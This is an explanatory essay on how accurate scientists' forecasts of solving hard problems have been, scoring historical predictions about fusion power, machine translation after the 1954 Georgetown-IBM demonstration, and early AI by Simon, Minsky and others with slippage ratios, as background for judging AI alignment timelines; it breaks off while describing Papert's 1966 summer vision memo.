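# How accurate scientists have been about when hard problems would be solved

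## What a forecast of a solution says and how it is scored

Scientists have often predicted when hard problems would be solved. In 1955, for example, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled nuclear fusion within two decades. People now make similar predictions about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Past predictions can help people judge an estimate that alignment will take ten years, because they show how accurate such estimates have been and whether they tend to be too early or too late.

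Scoring these forecasts takes some care because people use the word "prediction" for quite different kinds of claims, and a predicted date can be wrong in more than one way.

### Five kinds of statement

A date forecast states that a named problem will be solved by, or around, a given date. Bhabha made his on 8 August 1955, while opening the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva, according to a biography excerpted in Governance Now's *Homi Bhabha*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) reprinted the text, in which the forecast begins "I venture to predict", in a booklet on the history of fusion research. He seems to have stuck to his date, whereas a forecaster who answers "twenty years" every time never has a date to miss. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports second-hand that when someone asked him at the next conference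 how long the work would now take, he answered twenty minus two. The conferences were three years apart, so the story may not be accurate.

A conditional forecast is a date forecast that holds only if something else happens, such as a stated level of funding. The British physicist John Cockcroft gave one at the second Geneva conference, in 1958, in closing remarks that the IAEA booklet also reprints. He agreed with a colleague that break-even, the point where fusion yields as much energy as goes in, might well take ten years. Then, "even if we are successful", it would probably take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. That second estimate runs from the date of break-even, so if break-even had never come, the estimate would be void and it would be unfair to score it as a miss. A condition can also make it hard to think of any outcome that would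 prove a forecast wrong. Time (1955) reported such a forecast by Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. He told reporters that, barring an early and unforeseen breakthrough, uranium would remain the standard reactor fuel for some time.

Statements of intent can also include dates. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of an OTexts online textbook, distinguishes a forecast, which is the most accurate prediction the available information allows, from a goal, which is what someone would like to happen, and from planning, which is working out the actions that would make the forecast match the goal. It adds that people too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

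A research plan lists steps and the dates on which people intend to take them. The plan for ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is to finish the first phase of assembly in 2033 and start research in 2034, according to UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034*. Any delay would be evidence about construction and budgets, and only indirectly about how hard fusion is.

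An official target is a date that a government or agency sets to organise other people's work. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) announced a plan to move from research to commercialisation. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy* both quote the Commission's call for a "comprehensive enabling framework by 2034" so that companies can build the first plants. The date is for the framework, not for a plant. But UA.News' headline was about commercial power plants by 2034, and the headline of The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* had the EU "pledging power plants and pilot facilities by 2034". If 2034 passes without a European fusion plant, someone will probably count the target as a failed prediction.

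The remaining kind is the promotional promise, a date that a company or laboratory announces to potential funders or customers. Helion, an American fusion startup, is a likely example. In January, Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy’s Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) reported that Helion was valued at $5.4 billion and aimed to begin commercial operation in three years. In September, TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reported that it planned to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Helion's engineers may believe these dates, but a company seeking money or customers has reason to announce an ambitious date whether or not its staff would bet on it, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of what they expect.

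Date forecasts and conditional forecasts express a belief about timing. Plans, targets and promises may not, so missed targets mostly show that officials set ambitious ones. Some statements are harder to classify. Bhabha chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, which could benefit from enthusiasm for fusion, but his statement counts as a forecast because he presented it as what he expected to happen.

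### Direction and size of error

A forecast is too early, or optimistic, if its date passes before the problem is solved, which means the forecaster underestimated the difficulty. It is too late if the problem is solved before that date, which means the forecaster overestimated the difficulty.

The size of the miss can be expressed as a slippage ratio:

slippage ratio = time the problem actually took ÷ time forecast

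A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. Bhabha forecast 20 years. By 2026, 71 years had passed, and Observer reported in January of that year that no fusion power plant was in operation. If a working power plant is the test, his ratio is therefore more than 71 ÷ 20, or 3.55. Statisticians call this a censored case, meaning that the problem is still unsolved when someone examines the record, so only a lower bound on the ratio is available. Bhabha's bound rises by 0.05 each year until a plant opens, and a plant that opened in 2035 would fix the ratio at 4.

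His date has passed, so we at least know the direction of his error. Helion's promise runs to the end of 2028, and until then it can prove too late (if the electricity flows ahead of schedule) but not too early. The same is true of every recent forecast whose date lies ahead. A tally of only the recent forecasts that already have an outcome will therefore be biased towards "too late", whichever way forecasters actually tend to err.

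Measuring errors in years can rank forecasts differently from measuring them as ratios of actual to forecast time. A two-year estimate for a job that takes four years and a twenty-year estimate for one that takes forty both have a ratio of 2, but the first is off by two years and the second by twenty. The ordinary average of ratios can also make forecasts look optimistic when their errors balance. If one problem takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, while the geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1. A group with a geometric mean of 1 has no overall bias towards optimism or pessimism, but its errors can still be very large, for example if half its forecasts are too short by a factor of five and half are too long by the same factor.

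Some forecasts that give a date do not fit the ratio because they don't predict an event that could come early or late. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, cites a correct forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in the year 2000. In a study that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, the scorers treated every forecast as one about timing, and they recorded many forecasts of this sort with a timing error of zero years.

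### Calibration, and why a bare date cannot show it

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration can only be measured over a set of forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not.

Bhabha attached no probability to 1975, and hardly anyone who names a date does. Suppose a scientist names dates for a hundred problems, and fifty are solved in time. She was perfectly calibrated if she meant that each problem had even odds of being solved by its date, but badly overconfident if she meant that she was 90% sure. The dates and outcomes alone are therefore not enough to judge her calibration. Open Philanthropy makes this argument about long-range forecasts in general, and found that the forecasting exercises it looked at often gave no degree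 of confidence.

Words like "likely" hardly help. The essay repeats a story from a book on forecasting by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs landing had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he meant odds of three to one against.

A forecaster who always names the date by which a solution is as likely as not, and judges it well, will still be too early half the time, so a missed date is not by itself a sign of bad judgement. Good calibration does not prove skill either, since anyone can achieve it by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A clear majority of misses in the same direction would count against scientists as a group, but only if they meant their dates as central estimates rather than best cases.

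### What counts as solved

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a test, ideally fixed in advance, that decides whether the problem counts as solved. Bhabha gave only a loose one when he predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Scientific American reported in October 1955 that he had said it would be possible to derive energy from the controlled fusion of heavy hydrogen. Time reported that he had predicted "useful electric power" by 1975, which is a much stricter criterion.

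On Time's version, the forecast has still not been fulfilled. On Bhabha's own version, one could argue that it was fulfilled in 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California became the first site to achieve ignition, which POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* describes as a reaction that yields more energy than it took to start. By that reading, the solution took 67 years instead of the forecast 20, a ratio of 3.35. He was too early by a similar factor on both versions, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

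A forecast's score can depend heavily on how its terms are interpreted. Open Philanthropy's collected examples include a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecasters did well if it means thousands, but were too early if it means billions.

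One remedy for a vague forecast is to name the judges beforehand. The essay describes a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether certain companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote. Naming judges makes it possible to score almost any vague forecast, but it takes effort, and forecasters must also predict how the judges will think.

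AI alignment has no agreed criterion of this kind. The definition includes the word "reliably" but no failure rate, and it covers systems more capable than people, whose behaviour people may find hard to check. So two researchers could watch the same system for a year and disagree about whether its developers had solved the problem.

### Three views of the record

One view is that scientists underestimate how hard problems are. Its best-known support is research on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the fallacy in the 1970s, argued that people picture the steps ahead of them and neglect how long comparable work took. Sceptics of AI promises also think researchers underestimate difficulty. They say that since the 1950s researchers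 have treated success on a narrow demonstration as a large part of solving the general problem, when the hard part was still to come. On this view, a ten-year estimate for alignment should be longer.

The opposite view is that scientists overestimate difficulty. The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke's law contains no dates, but "never" can be read as a forecast with an infinite horizon, so its slippage ratio falls to zero on the day the thing arrives. Many people who have scored recent forecasts of AI progress now also argue that difficulty is overestimated, with better data than Clarke had, because AI systems reached a number of milestones earlier than forecast.

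Others think that the direction of error varies with the problem, or that it can't be determined from the surviving record. Open Philanthropy mostly takes the second view. It looked for lessons in past long-range forecasts and reported that "it is difficult to learn much of value" from them. It also noted that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible usually list a few forecasts that look prescient, that people who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly, and that both lists are accurate.

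That complaint raises a disputed question, whether the remembered cases are representative. Bhabha's forecast is famous at least partly because it failed, while a correct estimate for an unglamorous problem doesn't make much of a story. Selection bias, the distortion that comes from examining an unrepresentative sample, could therefore make scientists look steadily optimistic when they aren't. It could also make them look too pessimistic, since "experts said it was impossible" is a good story too.

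People who score forecasts also disagree about what counts as solved. A stricter test makes the measured time to a solution longer, so forecasters look more optimistic. Someone who demands commercial electricity from fusion and someone who accepts a high score on an AI test may disagree more about criteria than about how accurate scientists have been.

They also differ over which past cases resemble alignment. A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one, and the choice of class can largely determine the forecast. Bhabha reminded his audience that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi first released atomic energy in a pile, and the Soviet delegation had brought to Geneva a model of a fission power plant that was already a year old. Fission had taken about twelve years to get from the first pile to a power plant, so two decades for fusion looked cautious,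 and according to Time, Bhabha insisted that he was speaking conservatively. Three years later, the physicist Edward Teller compared fusion with flight a century earlier, when there was still no theory of turbulent flow. That comparison suggests a wait of some 45 years, and Cockcroft remarked that Teller's timescale was longer than his own. Alignment might likewise belong with fusion, with the AI milestones that were reached sooner than forecast, or in a class with few earlier members, because the systems that researchers are trying to align keep changing while they work.

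## Machine translation after the 1954 demonstration

People who think scientists underestimate difficulty often point to machine translation. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions at a rate of one every six or seven seconds. The New York Times put the story on its front page. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, told the audience that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Computers did not meet that schedule, but how late they were depends on what he meant by translating in important fields.

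### One sentence through the machine

The system translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using six grammar rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings. According to Hutchins's (2004) history of the project, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and three codes. The first code selected a rule, and the other two were tags that the rules for neighbouring entries searched for.

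One of reporters' favorite sentences was "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu". The first word has a single English equivalent, so the program printed "magnitude". The stem *ugl-* has two, "coal" and "angle". Its first code, 121, triggered a rule that selected "coal" if the next entry carried the tag 221 and "angle" if it carried 222. The next entry, the ending *-a*, carries 222, so the program selected "angle". The ending had its own rule, which checked the previous entry for the tag 23. That tag was absent, so the program printed "of" and reversed the order, which gave "of angle".

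Near the end of the sentence, the preposition *k* could mean "to" or "for". The stem after it, *radyius-*, carries the code 221, so the program chose "to". The last ending, *-u*, would normally have produced another "to", but the program found the code 23 on *k* and left the ending untranslated. The result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

### What the chosen sentences left out

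The choice between "coal" and "angle", which impressed reporters, was easier than it looked because the program did not have to decide between two meanings of the same written word. As Hutchins points out, Russian has two separate words with different endings (*ugla* is "of angle", *uglya* is "of coal"). The ambiguity arose only because the dictionary stored both under one stem, and the next few letters always settled it.

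The Georgetown linguists chose the sentences first, so they could list only the English equivalents that suited those sentences. The preposition *k* has many translations, but they gave it only two. They included no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and very few English articles, which are hard to supply because Russian has none. With a larger dictionary and sentences they had not chosen, every new word would have brought more meanings, and words already in the dictionary would have appeared in contexts where neither of their two equivalents fitted.

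Hutchins thinks the demonstration was not a trick, at least for the chemistry sentences, which made up most of the set. The program did apply its rules to them, and with more vocabulary it could have translated other sentences built on the same patterns. The twenty or so sentences on other subjects, which the newspapers preferred, depended on entries and codes that the team had made specially for them. In 1956 Georgetown got the money for a full-scale project with more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

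### What Dostert predicted

*Electronic Translation* (1954), an unsigned note in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, quotes Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence", computer conversion of meaning between languages "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Dostert stressed that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He expected work to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field, and estimated that translating scientific and technical literature might need as many as one hundred rules, rather than the six used in the demonstration.

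Later summaries often say the researchers claimed that translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. This is a much bolder forecast than Dostert's, because it leaves out his "may well", his restriction to certain areas and his warning that a machine could not yet translate a whole book.

IBM made a related forecast. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints in full the New York Times report, in which IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said the company would design a special translating machine. IBM expected it to be ready in three to five years, when the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the linguistic part. So both organisations were planning around Georgetown's estimate of its own work.

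It is hard to tell how far Dostert believed his date. Hutchins thinks that attracting research funds was probably one of his more important aims, which would make the forecast partly promotional. Other research groups were dismissive of the demonstration and disliked the publicity. In *Science* the following year, Ornstein (1955) praised the experiment but wrote that the time was "still distant" when a machine could take in a Russian scientific book and return an acceptable translation. Dostert's forecast is therefore good evidence that an enthusiast can be badly wrong about his own project, but weaker evidence of what scientists in general expected. Optimism did spread, though, and Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and the wishful thinking of potential users.

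### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the best-known argument that the goal itself could not be achieved. He was a mathematician at the Hebrew University who had earlier worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel asked readers to imagine a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

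"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader knows at once that it means the enclosure here, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies that fact. Checking which words appear nearby isn't enough either. Bar-Hillel noted that a program that linked "pen" with "inkstand" would interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

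Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why they could not give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Storing facts would not be enough, because people infer new ones as they need them. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

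Bar-Hillel granted that sentences like this might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, a service that promised the quality of a qualified translator would need a human editor. He also explained why progress looked better than it was. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program narrows them down until only four words are ambiguous, with three possible translations each. That leaves 81 renderings, so the program seems to have done over 99% of the work, but the four remaining words may take far more effort than the other sixteen. He called this the "80% fallacy", the assumption that the last fifth of a job will take a quarter of the effort already spent, when it takes many times as much.

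### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the agencies funding the research wanted advice, and the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), compared machine translation with human translation on cost, speed and quality.

The US Air Force had been running a Russian-to-English service since February 1964, with people correcting the computer's output. It cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for its outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government service that used freelance translators, charged the equivalent of $21.60, and science editors generally ranked its work higher. Twenty-three translators who tried both correcting the computer's output and translating from scratch averaged 8.7 words a minute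 at each. The four fastest were about a third slower when correcting.

The committee had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same book. The scale ran from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear), and a 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. In a separate test on physics texts, readers' comprehension was 29% lower with uncorrected machine output than with human translation, and 13% lower with corrected output.

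Uncorrected output was cheap, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, but it took twice as long to read. The committee valued a reader's time at $10 an hour and put the extra reading time at 0.08 hours per 1,000 words. With N readers, the saving over the freelance service was

$21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80 × N

which turns into a loss at the eighteenth reader. One agency sent most of its translations to 175 people.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This was partly a judgement about demand, as the committee found no shortage of translators and wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. It did not claim the problem was insoluble. It quoted Victor Yngve, a machine translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but thought it "anybody's guess" how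 soon the necessary knowledge would come.

By then the government had spent some $20 million on the field over ten years. The committee had recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science. But according to Hutchins, its report virtually ended large-scale American funding, although Pangeanic, a translation company, notes that projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued until 1972 and 1975. Some of the delay after 1966 must therefore reflect a lack of money as well as the difficulty of the problem, but the government cut funding because the results had been poor.

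### From rules to language models

The methods that eventually worked were not a longer list of Dostert's rules. Around 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM began to estimate translations from large collections of text that people had already translated, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. For a French sentence F, their program searched for the English sentence E with the highest value of

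P(E) × P(F | E)

The first term is the probability that E is a natural English sentence, and the second is the probability of F as a translation of E. Nobody had to write a rule for each ambiguous word, because the counts gave a higher probability to whichever translation was usual in that context. But the programs used only a few words of context at a time, so they could still mistranslate sentences like Bar-Hillel's.

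In 2014 researchers at Google and the University of Montreal showed that neural networks could translate whole sentences. The Montreal group added attention, a mechanism that gives every source word a new weight for each word of the translation. Google Translate began switching to neural networks in 2016, and in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built almost entirely on attention. Large language models use the same design. They train on enormous amounts of general text and learn from it many of the ordinary facts, such as the sizes of boxes and pens, that Bar-Hillel thought no one could supply.

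Bar-Hillel's own forecasts were too pessimistic. In 1960 he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in his story, which current language models do easily. Bar-Hillel (1962) added that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He was right about what translation requires and about the programs of his day, but wrong that no program could ever meet the requirement.

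### The claim of human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators, who saw a human and a machine translation side by side and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. When judging single sentences, they chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When judging whole documents, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%, which was a significant difference. Whole documents can reveal errors that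 single sentences don't, such as a company's name changing from one sentence to the next.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. Although Microsoft had met its own definition, the human translations were significantly better than its system's on text originally written in Chinese.

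Systems have improved a good deal since then. Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who organise the main task at WMT, the field's annual evaluation, subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In 2025 they chose harder texts, and subtitled their findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. In widely written languages, systems now make most of their errors on difficult material. Translation quality is still clearly lower for languages such as Maasai, which have little text to train on.

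### How late was it?

Dostert did not specify what would count as fulfilling his forecast, so the slippage ratio depends on how one interprets the forecast. The table counts from January 1954 and uses both of his figures.

| Reading of the forecast | When it came true | Years taken | Ratio (5 years) | Ratio (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use in a technical area, with human correction | 1964 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
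| Useful uncorrected translation in several languages | about 2016 | 62 | 12.4 | 20.7 |
| "A solved problem" | not by 2026 | over 72 | over 14.4 | over 24 |

The first reading is generous, since the Air Force service handled only Russian and relied on people to finish the translations. The second is closest to his words, but its date is a matter of judgement. Someone satisfied with the rougher statistical services of 2006 would get a ratio of 10.4 for the five-year figure. The third tests a claim he did not make.

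Dostert did not make his forecast conditional on funding, but one could also argue for measuring it from June 1956, when Georgetown received its first large grant. That would lower the first ratio to about 1.5. In 1962, six years after the grant, Georgetown tried to produce useful translations. ALPAC reported that people still had to correct them, and that the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

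## Early artificial intelligence: the Dartmouth proposal and the summer vision project

Two documents often cited as examples of overoptimism in early artificial intelligence (AI) are not strong evidence of it, because they promised much less than people remember. People often remember the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College as a plan to build a thinking machine in two months, and a 1966 MIT memo as a mathematician's request that students solve computer vision over the summer. The dated forecasts that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky made between 1957 and 1967 are better evidence, and nearly all of them were too early by a factor of about two or more.

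### What the Dartmouth organisers promised

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a two-month study by ten people. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had helped design the IBM 701, the computer that ran the Georgetown translation program. They started from the conjecture that people can "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it, but they gave no date for when a machine would do so.

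The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. The organisers thought "a significant advance" was possible on "one or more of these problems" if a carefully chosen group worked together for a summer. They then listed seven topics:

- automatic computers, and how to write programs that make full use of them
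- how to program a computer to use a language
- "neuron nets", or how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts
- how to measure the size of a calculation, so that a machine need not try every possible answer
- self-improvement
- how machines could form abstractions from sensory and other data
- randomness and creativity, and whether a guided element of chance separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking

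One significant advance on one problem would have fulfilled this forecast, and the organisers did not define "significant". They acknowledged gaps, including that nobody had precisely formulated their main idea about language or worked out examples. Their boldest claim was that the major obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, not a lack of machine capacity.

### What the workshop produced

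McCarthy, who had the idea for the workshop, described it from memory in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). The organisers had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500. The money came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others stayed only for short periods that did not all overlap. "There was no real joint work", McCarthy wrote, and nobody produced a report.

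The forecast was conditional on the group working together for a summer. The group never did, so strictly the forecast can't be scored, and it would be hard to score anyway. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw reported on the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems, and Arthur Samuel of IBM reported on a program that learned checkers. Either program might count as a significant advance, but neither came out of the workshop.

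McCarthy could recall only a few results that came out of the Dartmouth workshop. Minsky suggested that a program could use a figure to guide its reasoning in geometry, and by 1959 Herbert Gelernter at IBM had built a geometry theorem prover. McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw, which led him to start work on the programming language Lisp in 1958. He called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences.

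Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh give a harsher assessment in *AI prediction case study 1*. They found little excessive optimism in the proposal's wording, but judged its predictions "very wrong" because the tasks were much harder than the organisers had claimed and were still not completed decades later. They suggest that the organisers relied on human intuitions about difficulty. Computers could already do calculations that few people could manage, so there was no obvious reason to think that parsing English would be much harder.

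This verdict on the forecast seems unfair, since the organisers never said that anyone would complete the tasks, but it may be a fair verdict on what they privately expected. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, cites McCarthy's remark at a 2006 conference that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

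On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America. He and Newell had written it together, and it appeared the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the predictions Simon made for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
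- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon said that these things would happen, whereas Dostert had said only that translation "may well" arrive. But Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". His examples included the theorem prover, a program that could tell an O from an A, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, which a judge he considered competent had told him was interesting.

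IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match in May 1997. That was 39.5 years after the speech, for a slippage ratio of about 4. No computer was close to being the best player in 1967. Deep Blue never held the title, and Simon's forecast could be called void because the rules kept computers out of the championship, but the forecast's exception for such rules seems to be about the formal title.

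The date for the theorem depends on interpretation. In 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Using that date gives a ratio of 3.9. But people had posed the question, so anyone who thinks the computer must also come up with the theorem would choose a later date. A more generous reader might choose 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which would lower the ratio to 1.9.

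The music forecast is impossible to score fairly because Simon did not say which critics he meant or how many. He already had one favourable judge in 1957, and critics were still arguing in the 1990s about a program by the composer David Cope that imitated Bach. The psychology forecast was clearly wrong, because most psychological theories are still verbal or statistical, even though psychologists use many computer models. Its ratio is over 6.8, although its success depended on psychologists' tastes as well as the difficulty of a problem.

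In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published his chess forecast. Simon replied that he regarded his predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He had a point about what computers would eventually do, but his date for a computer beating the chess champion was about thirty years too early.

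### From twenty years to three

Simon made an even better-known forecast, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which means the twenty years ended in 1980.

Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services. But this doesn't soften the claim much. Comparative advantage means that people will specialise in the jobs where machines have the smallest lead, even if machines can do every job. Simon's forecast about technology was therefore still very bold, though his forecast about employment was modest. Machines still can't do all the work that people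 can (they are bad at plumbing, for instance), so his ratio is over 3.2.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, was unusual in saying how uncertain he was. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, provided that someone built one within a century. That gave a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his date for machines of this power had become sixteen years later. All of these dates passed without such a machine, so his ranges were too early and too narrow.

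Minsky was vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which no outcome could have proved wrong. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, he was too early, because no such machines existed in 1997. People disagree about whether the language models of the mid-2020s fulfil the forecast. The ratio of actual to predicted time is about 2 if they do and higher if they don't.

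The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal.

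There are good reasons to believe Minsky's denial. Muehlhauser cites Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project that the article described, who said that Darrach had made up quotations and described things he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had an obvious motive for denying the quotation, and his 1967 forecast shows that he was hardly a sceptic. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", a range so wide that almost no outcome could contradict it. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981.

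Darrach wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's date wishful and that many told him "give us 15 years". But in a 1972 poll, most of the computer scientists who responded expected it to take more than twenty years. If the Minsky quotation is genuine, its ratio is already nearly 7 even using the eight-year figure, but Darrach's report alone is not strong enough evidence to include it in the table.

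| Forecast | Due | Came true | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer as chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 | about 4 |
| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1996, on one reading | 3.9 |
| Music that critics value (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | no agreed test | none |
| Most psychological theories as programs (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | not by 2026 | over 6.8 |
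| Machines able to do any human work (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | not by 2026 | over 3.2 |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | about 1997 | disputed | about 2 or more |

These six forecasts came from three men who knew each other's work and were excited by the same few programs. Their errors are therefore not independent, and the forecasts are much weaker evidence about scientists in general than forecasts from six unconnected people would be.

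### The summer vision memo

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), an MIT memo dated 7 July, is more modest. It describes the project as an attempt to "use our summer workers effectively" in building "a significant part of a visual system". Seymour Papert worked with Minsky in MIT's AI group and chose the task partly because people could work on pieces of it separately.

Papert's primary goal was figure-ground analysis, in which a program would divide a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The program would also need to analyse the shape and surface of each region to do this, so he thought figure-ground analysis was inseparable in practice from his next goal, region description. The final goal was object identification, naming objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

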